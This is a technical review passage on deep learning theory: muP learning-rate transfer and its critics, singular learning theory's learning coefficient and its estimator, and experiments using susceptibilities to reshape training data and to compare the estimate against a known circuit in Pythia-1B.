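*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models trained with variants of muP, including Falcon-H1, MiniCPM, Cerebras-GPT and Cohere's Command A. For some commercial models, the evidence is only indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a muP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote. Particle physicists also use muP. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), they tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on larger ones. muP is used much more widely than any of the generalization measures.

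The rules have to be derived again for new architectures. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives them for a form of attention in which several components share part of their computation, and *Complete-muE* (2026) extends transfer to mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many sub-networks.

muP works in practice, but its theory may be wrong about why. The rule assumes that the changes to a unit's weights line up with its inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models and found that it holds only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that each training step combines corrections for about a million pieces of text, while a layer has at most about 6,000 inputs. The correction for one piece lines up with that piece's input, but the others, which point in unrelated directions, are so numerous that their combined effect can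 be larger.

Once the alignment has broken down, narrow and wide networks need weight changes of the same relative size, but muP prescribes smaller ones for wide networks. Weight decay can correct this. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its strength. The weights eventually settle at a size where this shrinkage balances the growth from training, and from then on the relative change per step depends only on the product ηλ. Dividing η by m and multiplying λ by m keeps this product the same, so wide and narrow networks end up with equal relative changes. Kosson and colleagues got good transfer this way, but when they left λ unchanged, muP's smaller changes persisted and transfer was poor.

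On this account, muP mainly slows down early training. Engineers already do this with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually. A longer linear warmup didn't match muP, but an exponential one sometimes did. The exponential warmup could require tuning, however, and was less stable at high learning rates.

### Simpler alternatives

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which part of muP matters for hyperparameter transfer. They identified four differences between muP and standard settings and trained language models of up to about a billion parameters with all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate gave the standard settings essentially the same quality of transfer as full muP. However, their "standard" settings already divide every layer's learning rate by the width, as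 muP does for hidden layers, so the result doesn't count against that rule. It suggests that an engineer who follows the rule mainly needs to exempt the embedding layer and can skip most of muP's other changes. They used one dataset and ran each configuration once.

Ordinary curve fitting poses a stronger challenge to muP transfer. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) found the best learning rates for four smaller models and fitted a formula to them. Under the formula, the best rate falls by about 14% when the model's size doubles and by about 22% when the amount of data doubles. They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the fitted rate gave better results than muP transfer. After a final phase of training, the smaller model scored 43.51% with the fitted rate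 and 42.23% with muP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues also found that giving the embedding layer its own learning rate made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. Zhou and colleagues' models were of a different type and included a newer component that normalizes the signals inside attention. When they left this component out, the instability that muP is meant to prevent reappeared. Better architectures may have removed part of the problem that muP solves.

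A stable learning rate also doesn't guarantee the best model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compared four sizes of a model trained on records of user behaviour. The best learning rate varied by a factor of two with muP and by a factor of five with the default settings, but the default settings gave a lower loss at every size. These results make muP a mixed case on the fourth check, because it clearly beats copying a learning rate unchanged but doesn't always beat a fitted formula or well-tuned defaults.

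According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of learning rate transfer across widths dates from 2026 and covers only linear networks. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of muP doesn't fully explain its success, since the theory describes infinitely wide networks and real networks have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets.

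### The debate over a "mechanics" of learning

Simon and colleagues cite muP as evidence that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a theory like those of physics that predicts average behaviour from a few large-scale quantities. Much of this work relies on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one and that adding units mostly reduces the error. They admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise. It would be false if finite size had a general benefit that networks couldn't get any other way.

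In *Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the paper, Lawrence Chan argued that the field had mostly explained facts experimenters already knew. Chan considered muP the main exception, but thought people could have found its rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. Chan added that conversations with engineers suggested academic theory hadn't helped them build language models. The list of models trained with muP is some evidence against that last point, though engineers can apply the rules without knowing the theory. Chan also objected that learning mechanics isn't meant to uncover the algorithm inside a particular network, so it can't be used to audit one.

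One commenter thought the theory's lack of connection to leading models suggested that researchers need a theory of data instead. Chan replied that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must account for what a network is trained to learn. Chan also doubted that the heavy mathematics was necessary, since much simpler toy models of how networks store features had led to tools in use at a leading AI company.

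Days later, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had credited muP to one brilliant person, but on rereading the literature saw that Yang had built on earlier Google Brain research into how signals travel through random networks. At least one tradition in deep learning theory had therefore made cumulative progress and had its predictions confirmed in practice. Chan still saw no theory that explains why networks generalize or which features they learn, and still thought the classical bounds had failed.

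Learning rates do transfer, as the theory predicted, but Kosson and colleagues found that in long training runs they do so partly because weight decay overrides the theory's rule.

A commenter on the second post objected that muP only keeps the sizes of a network's internal signals stable, and that this seems unlikely to lead to any understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that muP by itself isn't relevant to safety, but had mentioned it as a practical success of deep learning theory, which people dismiss for having none.

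Simon and colleagues make a more ambitious case for safety, hoping that theory will give regulators a clear description of the systems they regulate and provide a firmer basis for interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. For example, theory could establish when a feature corresponds to a single direction in a network's activity, as many interpretability methods assume. So far muP offers little support for this hope, because its rules depend on the size of the internal signals and not on what they represent.

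## Singular learning theory: the learning coefficient and its estimator

muP tells engineers how fast to train a network, but has little to do with which solution the network ends up with. Singular learning theory is about the solution. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed it over two decades as a theory of Bayesian statistics, and researchers at the University of Melbourne and the research organization Timaeus have since applied it to deep learning and alignment. It predicts that when several solutions fit the data about equally well, Bayesian inference prefers the one whose parameters have the most room to vary.

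### Where classical statistics breaks down

Many classical theorems assume that a model is regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always produce different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions at some nonzero rate.

The second condition needs a way to measure change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the true distribution q of the data with a model's distribution p for parameters w:

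K(w) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) )

K(w) is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a 90% probability, it is about 0.51. With the usual losses, a network's average loss on new data is K(w) plus a constant.

The Fisher information matrix measures how fast a model's predictions change as its parameters move in each direction. Suppose a model multiplies its input by u + v. Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 leaves the predictions unchanged, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. Mathematicians call a matrix with such a direction singular, which gives the theory its name.

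All ordinary neural networks are singular, if only because their weights can be rescaled like a and b in the first section. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at Melbourne and one of Lau's co-authors, considers this rescaling fairly dull because it is possible almost everywhere. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan (2024), he said that the theory is interesting because different solutions have different amounts of freedom.

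### Measuring the freedom

Take a point w* where the loss is at a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (In some cases the formula has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), which matters less.) A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly as good as the best.

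With one parameter u and a loss of u², the loss is below ε when u is between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. The other cases work the same way.

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² | an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u² + v² | a disc of area πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | a strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | an interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
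| unaffected by u | every value of u | 0 |

The model that multiplies by u + v has two parameters but the same learning coefficient as a model with one. In the u⁴ case, the Fisher information is also zero, but u isn't completely free because the loss eventually rises, so u adds half as much to the coefficient as an ordinary parameter does.

For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which matches classical parameter counting. In a singular model λ can be much lower. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) calculates λ for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. In a typical solution that needs all its units, a unit with 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights adds 109/2 to λ, rather than 110/2. The difference comes from rescaling, which confirms that rescaling alone lowers λ only slightly.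 Having units that the solution can do without reduces λ far more.

Lau and colleagues also show that once the error is small, specifying the parameters precisely enough to halve it again takes about λ more bits, where λ is the learning coefficient. They prove that smooth, reversible reparametrization leaves λ unchanged. For the network with weights a and b, λ is 1/2 at both settings compared in the first section, while the fragility bound S differs between them.

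Exact values are hard to get for larger models. Watanabe's method uses a theorem from algebraic geometry to change coordinates until the loss looks like a product of powers, from which λ can be read off, but each type of model needs its own analysis. Kurumadani (2026) writes in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that there are still no broadly applicable formulas even for networks with a single hidden layer. Kurumadani derives upper bounds, which match the known values when the network has one input but can be too high when it has more.

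### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

In Bayesian inference, the posterior distribution weights each parameter setting by how well it fits the data. After n examples, a setting whose loss is higher by ε has e^(−nε) times the weight. With 1,000 examples, an extra loss of 0.01 cuts the weight by a factor of about 22,000. Nearly all the weight therefore lies on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

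The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so the preferred region is the one with the lowest F. Multiplying e^(−nL) by (1/n)^λ and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the region's best point. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes complexity. Since n grows faster than log n, the first term outweighs the second as n increases.

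Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but its coefficient is higher by 10. The difference in free energy is

F_A − F_B = 0.001n − 10 log n

With 50,000 examples this is about −58, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the simpler A. With 200,000 it is about +78, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours B. A and B are equally probable near n = 117,000, and 5,000 more examples make B about 100 times as probable as A. A sudden switch like this is called a phase transition.

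The formula leaves out smaller terms. If they favoured A by a constant 20, the switch would happen at about 138,000 examples instead. Such a constant comes partly from the prior (the probability distribution over parameters before any data is seen), and Murfet told Filan that in one toy model it was large enough to matter at the sample sizes in the experiments.

The same coefficient appears in a theorem about generalization. When n is large, the expected error of Bayesian predictions exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n. These predictions average over the whole posterior, and nobody can compute that average for a large network.

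### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Watanabe's original coefficient describes a model's best solutions overall. Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient (LLC), which uses only the volume around one minimum, so it can describe a particular trained network. Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so their estimator moves the weights at random and records how much the loss rises.

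The first step is to choose which settings to sample. Lau and colleagues give a setting w the probability

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

where L is now the training loss. The first term favours settings with a low loss. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly, and the estimator uses β = 1/log n, a value that Watanabe had shown gives the right answer for large n. The second term works like a spring that pulls the weights back towards the trained network w*, with strength γ. Without it, the sampler could wander off and measure a different solution.

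To draw the samples, the estimator uses stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w* and repeats the step

w_new = w + (s/2) [ −nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + noise

where s is the step size and the noise is random with variance s. This is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a spring and some random shaking, and each step costs about as much as a training step.

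The loss climbs at first and then levels off. After discarding the climb, one averages the loss over the remaining samples and computes

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*)

With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700. If the shaking raises the loss from 0.100 to 0.123, the estimate is about 200.

The formula works because of how each direction contributes to the estimate under this distribution. If we ignore the spring, a direction in which the loss is ½cu² adds exactly 1/2, however large the curvature c is, and a direction in which the loss is u⁴ adds 1/4. Both values match the table.

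The spring distorts this somewhat. A direction with curvature c then adds

½ × nβc / (nβc + γ)

With 100,000 examples and γ = 1, a direction with a curvature of 1 adds almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate, but one with a curvature of 0.0001 adds only about 0.23. The estimate therefore depends on γ, which the theory doesn't fix. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the method recovers the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they haven't proved it.

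The estimate also depends on the sampler's step size and number of steps. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation diverges. The sampler can also reach a lower loss than it started from, which makes the estimate negative, although a true learning coefficient can't be.

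Lau and colleagues point out that the estimator resembles the PAC-Bayes measures from the section on generalization. Those measures usually perturb the weights with Gaussian noise of the same variance in every direction, whereas in SGLD the loss determines how far the weights can move in each direction.

### Calibration on linear networks

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose learning coefficient has an exact formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Each computes the same function as a single matrix, but its parameters can vary in complicated ways.

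The researchers generated more than 500 of these networks at random, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the true values closely at every scale. They remained accurate when the researchers started from a minimum found by stochastic gradient descent instead of from the exact solution.

The estimator needed some tuning. The largest networks needed steps 25 times smaller than the smallest ones, and five times as many of them, and some runs still diverged. When the true learning coefficient is unknown, researchers have to judge the settings from indirect signs, such as whether the loss has levelled off.

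Murfet had been extremely pessimistic about estimating the coefficient in large models, and told Filan that the accuracy was a surprise. Murfet also warned that the freedom in linear networks is less complicated than in real ones, and that nobody knows whether the estimates are accurate for language models. Murfet trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value. The next section covers those measurements and the estimator's failure at larger scales.

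### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

Engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. The posterior spreads probability over all solutions, while gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the solution with the most posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues add that the theory's phase transitions happen as the number of examples grows, whereas a network can change abruptly during training on a fixed dataset. They use the LLC to determine which solution is statistically preferred, and treat the timing of the switch as a separate question about optimization.

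Stochastic gradient descent is noisy, and with a constant learning rate it often behaves approximately like the Langevin sampling in the estimator. Murfet told Filan that in a toy model gradient descent seemed to move toward solutions with higher posterior probability, but he doubted that anyone would soon settle the general relationship. The analogy between training and sampling is most plausible when training could reach either of two similar solutions from the same point. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path that training takes.

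Murfet also argued that the LLC can be useful without this link, because it measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. If it keeps tracking structures that researchers can confirm by other means, the missing proof will matter less. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it drops the theory's explanation of why training should tend toward a low LLC.

The theorems also assume that the network is at a minimum of the loss on all possible data. Real training often stops before reaching a minimum, and it uses only a sample of the data.

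### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory can't explain why neural networks generalize. A low learning coefficient means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent, but it doesn't guarantee that the function is simple in the ordinary sense or likely to predict new data correctly. Skalse doesn't object to the theory's Bayesian assumption, since gradient descent seems similar enough to Bayesian sampling in experiments.

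Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes a polynomial:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Skalse argued that the model would be biased toward x⁴ over a constant because more combinations of parameters produce x⁴. The example doesn't quite work because, with enough data to determine the whole polynomial, both functions have a learning coefficient of 5/2, with each of the five terms adding 1/2.

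Lau and colleagues supply an example that does work. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is correct, the best w is 1, and the loss near it grows as the square of the distance, so λ is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the best w is 0, and the loss grows as w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16. This model finds the lookup table much easier to represent than the simple function.

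Lau and colleagues accept that a preference for low LLC doesn't by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. They suspect that low LLC and simple functions coincide in real networks, where the parameters act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. Skalse also expects the two to be correlated, but thinks that assuming this makes the theory unnecessary. In Skalse's view, networks favour simple functions because random weights are far more likely to produce them than complicated ones. The function-based bound that did well in Zhang and Louis's audit is based on the same idea.

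In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, which Murfet thought singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data, and Murfet agreed that the theory is far from answering it. Murfet also conceded that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression, and said its value lay in understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training. Skalse agreed that it might help with that.

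### Singularities that are only approximate

Dmitry Vaintrob took part in the same discussion and thought then that realistic datasets were large enough for the theory to apply, but later argued the opposite in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theorems keep the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without limit. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula might be accurate only for an exponentially large dataset.

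The theorems also require the freedom in the parameters to be exact. Suppose the loss is u⁴ + 0.000001u². The second term dominates close enough to zero, so the true learning coefficient λ is 1/2. But this happens only where the loss is below about 10⁻¹², which would take around a trillion examples to detect. With any ordinary dataset, the model behaves as if λ were 1/4. A measured value would therefore describe the model sensibly but would differ from the λ in the theorem.

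Vaintrob expects this to be the normal case. For example, when a weight matrix is written as a product of two smaller ones, the theory gives a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, most of the singular values instead fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th largest. With an exponent of −0.4, the 100th is 16% of the first and the 1,000th is still 6%, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction for the free energy then fails badly, though the post only sketches the calculation.

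The other example is a network that learns modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A mean-field theory of the kind described in the previous section correctly predicts the network's free energy. The main term comes from the distribution of weights across many units rather than from any one singular point.

Vaintrob still thinks highly of the experiments. In physics, the quantity that the LLC estimator measures is a heat capacity, which is meaningful with or without singularities. On this view, the estimator could prove useful even if singular learning theory is the wrong explanation of what it measures.

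Murfet's defence of the LLC as a measure of sensitivity is compatible with this. But the calibration results don't answer Vaintrob, because Lau and colleagues generated their data from linear networks of the same design. An exact solution always existed, and when the target matrix lacked full rank, some of its singular values were exactly zero rather than merely close to zero.

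## Singular learning theory: what the measurements found

For linear networks, researchers checked their estimates of the learning coefficient against an exact formula. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a language model, so they compare those estimates with other observations, such as when a skill appears during training or how much the predictions change when they switch off part of the model.

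### Stages in small transformers

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of small transformers. Some were two-layer language models with about 3 million parameters, and others learned to solve linear regression problems. In both kinds, the LLC curve showed distinct stages of learning.

In mid-2023, Daniel Murfet predicted stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls, as if the network were finding a simpler way to do what it already does. Murfet based this prediction on the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, in which a solution can become preferable because its loss L is lower or because its coefficient λ is lower. Hoogland and colleagues later found one such stage in the language models and two in the regression models.

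George Wang and others later estimated the LLC of single attention heads by letting only that head's weights vary. These estimates separated heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms researchers already understood.

One critic objected that almost any test for large changes in a network would have revealed the stages in the small transformers. The critic accepted that the theory had made correct and non-trivial predictions, but didn't think this made it useful, since researchers could have answered the same questions by direct experiment. Murfet replied that the loss curve doesn't show these stages. Another signal, such as the size of the normalization weights, might change at the same moment, Murfet argued, but nobody would know in advance which of thousands of signals to watch. Murfet granted that the trace of the Fisher information, which sums the predictions' sensitivity over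 all weight directions, might also reveal such changes, though apparently not in one of the two regression stages.

### Choosing training data to shape a network

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would respond if one training example counted slightly more. Researchers can estimate it without retraining. They use the sampler from the previous section, SGLD, to draw many weight settings near the trained network. For each setting they record the property φ and the loss ℓ on the example, minus the average loss L on all examples. The susceptibility is

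χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose there are only two samples. The property φ is 2.0 in the first and 1.8 in the second, and ℓ − L is 0.1 in the first and −0.1 in the second. The covariance is 0.01, so χ is −0.01. Giving the example more weight would favour the second sample, where both the example's loss and φ are lower.

With several properties and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix. A small change dh in the weights of the examples then changes the properties by dμ = χ dh. Wang and Murfet turned this around. They choose the change they want and calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce it:

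dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. They call the method patterning.

Their first target was the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". The susceptibilities of a 3-million-parameter language model identified the words that engage this circuit. Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with those words counted zero, one, two or four times, with four models per setting. At zero, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. At four, it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This experiment is better evidence that the method can control a structure than that it can discover one, because a researcher who already knew what the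 circuit does could have picked out repeated phrases by hand.

The next experiment, which was harder to do by hand, used the parenthesis-sorting task of Li and colleagues, in which the training data fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. When two solutions have the same loss, the theory predicts that the model will learn the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models to find training strings that affect the two solutions differently. "Almost nested" strings nest properly except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings also have two extra parentheses of one kind, but for most of their length the running count of closing parentheses is higher than that of opening ones. Adding more of these should raise the LLC of the counting solution. Both rules reject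 both kinds of string, so the added strings aren't evidence for either rule over the other.

Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on strings that only the counting rule accepts. A score of 1 means a model rejected all of them, as the nesting rule requires. The average score was 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 with extra almost-nested strings, and all 100 of those models adopted the counting rule. It rose to 0.497 with extra almost-equal strings.

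Both shifts went the way Wang and Murfet wanted, but only one happened for the predicted reason. The almost-nested strings raised the LLC of nesting models and barely affected counting models, as expected. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of counting models, but they lowered the LLC of every model, and lowered it most for the nesting models. This still made the nesting solution simpler relative to the counting solution, so more models adopted it. The principle that models favor the solution with the lower LLC therefore held both times. Wang and Murfet suggest that the formula for predicting how the data changes the LLC may have failed the second time because it holds only for very small changes to the data.

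### Models with billions of parameters

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), by Einar Urdshals and colleagues, relates the LLC to minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If some weights can vary without affecting the loss, they can be stored with fewer digits. The team proved that, for large datasets, there is a code whose extra length depends on the LLC. They also estimated LLCs for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and studied how the estimates relate to practical compression methods. Researchers can use compression to check the LLC without understanding the model, but they can't use it to tell which mechanism a change in the LLC reflects.

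The work closest to a practical application involves a reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. They estimated the susceptibilities of 74,508 training pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

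The properties were the model's losses on three parts of a test called RM-Bench. In the Easy part, the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one. In the Normal part, the two answers have the same style. In the Hard part, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a model that relies on style gets it wrong. The target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard. Patterning gave each training pair a weight. Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, then retrained the model five times. A more detailed target used 15 losses, with separate ones for each subject area. The table gives average accuracy in percent. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

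| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, the model gained 14.2 percentage points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, so it relied less on style but wasn't more accurate overall. The gains on Hard were also uneven, with accuracy rising by 36 points for chat and only 0.3 for code.

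One severe side effect was a 44.1-point fall in Easy accuracy on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, where the model should prefer a full answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. When they reset the weights of those pairs to 1, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. An advantage of a method that works through the data is that researchers can find the examples responsible.

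Wang and colleagues also reweighted the pairs by the difference in length alone, without susceptibilities. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same run. They hadn't tuned this baseline, and they acknowledge that a different strength might have worked better. SteerRM, another method, suppresses formatting features inside the model without retraining it. Its best reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, though on a different reward model. Patterning needed about 2,000 hours on high-end processors to estimate the susceptibilities, plus a full retraining for each target. The weights could be reused within the Gemma family, where they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model and 13.6 in a larger one, but they added only 2.8 points in Meta's Llama 3.1. Better data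 can raise Hard accuracy far more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model built with 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5%.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither test was fully independent. They also changed the data far more than the linear formula allows for. They say that they took only the direction of the change from theory, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

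The result is also weaker evidence for singular learning theory than it may appear. The covariance formula also holds for ordinary statistical models, and the theory adds a proof that the estimates approach the right value in singular ones. Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older way of estimating how each training example affects a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary influence functions would produce equally good weights.

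### A test against a known circuit

None of these large-scale studies compared the LLC with an independently identified mechanism. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made this comparison for Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They divided the model into 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks that process each position in the text separately, and measured all 144 components at each of the 154 published checkpoints.

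The task was to close nested brackets of four types. The right answer depends on a stack, a running list of the brackets still open. The trained model chose the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without using any geometry, by switching off components and tracing the signals between them. They found 26 components in five stages, which read the brackets, update the stack, look up the required type, map it to a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. To check this account, they erased the part of the signal that encodes the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas erasing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

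If the theory describes the same computation, a component that matters more to the task should have more tightly constrained weights. Ji and colleagues measured a component's importance by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed. They measured the constraint mainly with the component's Fisher trace, which is proportional to the average change in the predictions when its weights move slightly in random directions.

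They then tested whether the two measures change at the same time. For each component, they calculated a partial rank correlation, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the median correlation across the 144 components was 0.51, and 97% of the components had a positive correlation. A repeat on new bracket strings gave similar results. These correlations use the Fisher trace, not an estimate of the LLC.

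Most of the agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median importance of all components instead of its own, the correlation dropped only slightly, to 0.50. When they used the importance of a randomly chosen other component, it was still 0.26. Components outside the circuit had a median correlation of 0.49, close to the 0.56 for those inside it. A researcher watching the Fisher trace could therefore see that the whole model was changing, but would have trouble telling which component was taking on a role.

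Ji and colleagues found part of the reason by combining weights from different checkpoints. Only 21% of the change in a component's Fisher trace came from its own weights. The rest came from earlier parts of the network, which determine the component's input, and from later parts, which determine how much its output matters.

The Fisher trace also failed to capture redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer can substitute for one another, so switching them all off at once does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate effects, but the summed traces had a correlation of only 0.03 with the joint effect.

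### What the estimate adds to Fisher information

Ji and colleagues defined a safe region around the trained weights in which the predictions stay almost the same. For example, accuracy may change by at most two percentage points. If the loss near the trained weights is a simple quadratic bowl, the LLC estimate for a component is

½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i)

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of its Fisher information, r is how far the samples may spread and τ is how strongly they favour a low loss. This is the formula for the spring's distortion from the previous section, with τ in place of nβ and 1/r² in place of γ.

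The sum is proportional to the Fisher trace when τr² is very small, and is about half the number of well-constrained directions when τr² is large.

The count is more informative about individual components than the trace is. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with a component's own importance and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. But the count worked worst for components inside the circuit, where it was most needed, with a correlation of 0.09 compared with 0.47 for those outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the trace but not the count.

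The count kept rising as τ grew, although in theory it should level off at the true LLC. Each tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and a million multiplied the count by about four, and beyond a million it grew even faster. The eigenvalues fall off gradually, with no gap between constrained and free directions, much as Vaintrob had argued for the singular values of trained weight matrices. The "number of constrained directions" for these components therefore depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

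Singular learning theory should add the most where the loss isn't quadratic, such as in a direction where it rises only as u⁴. Ji and colleagues found that the non-quadratic contribution typically made up 0.032% of the LLC estimate at τr² = 10,000. When they sampled the trained model at a lower setting, the estimate ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. Within the safe region, the estimate therefore summarizes the Fisher information, which researchers can compute without the theory.

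One measurement did give additional information: when Ji and colleagues varied two components together, the non-quadratic part of the response correlated at about 0.15 with the difference between the effect of removing both and the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For control pairs outside the circuit, the correlation was about 0.05. The association is weak, but it recurred in three independent sets of strings.

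The results cover one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.64 with their importance on the bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The estimate also depends on how the sampling spread is set, although the true LLC doesn't. Using the same absolute spread for every weight, instead of a spread relative to the size of the weights, raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56.

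### Why the standard sampler fails

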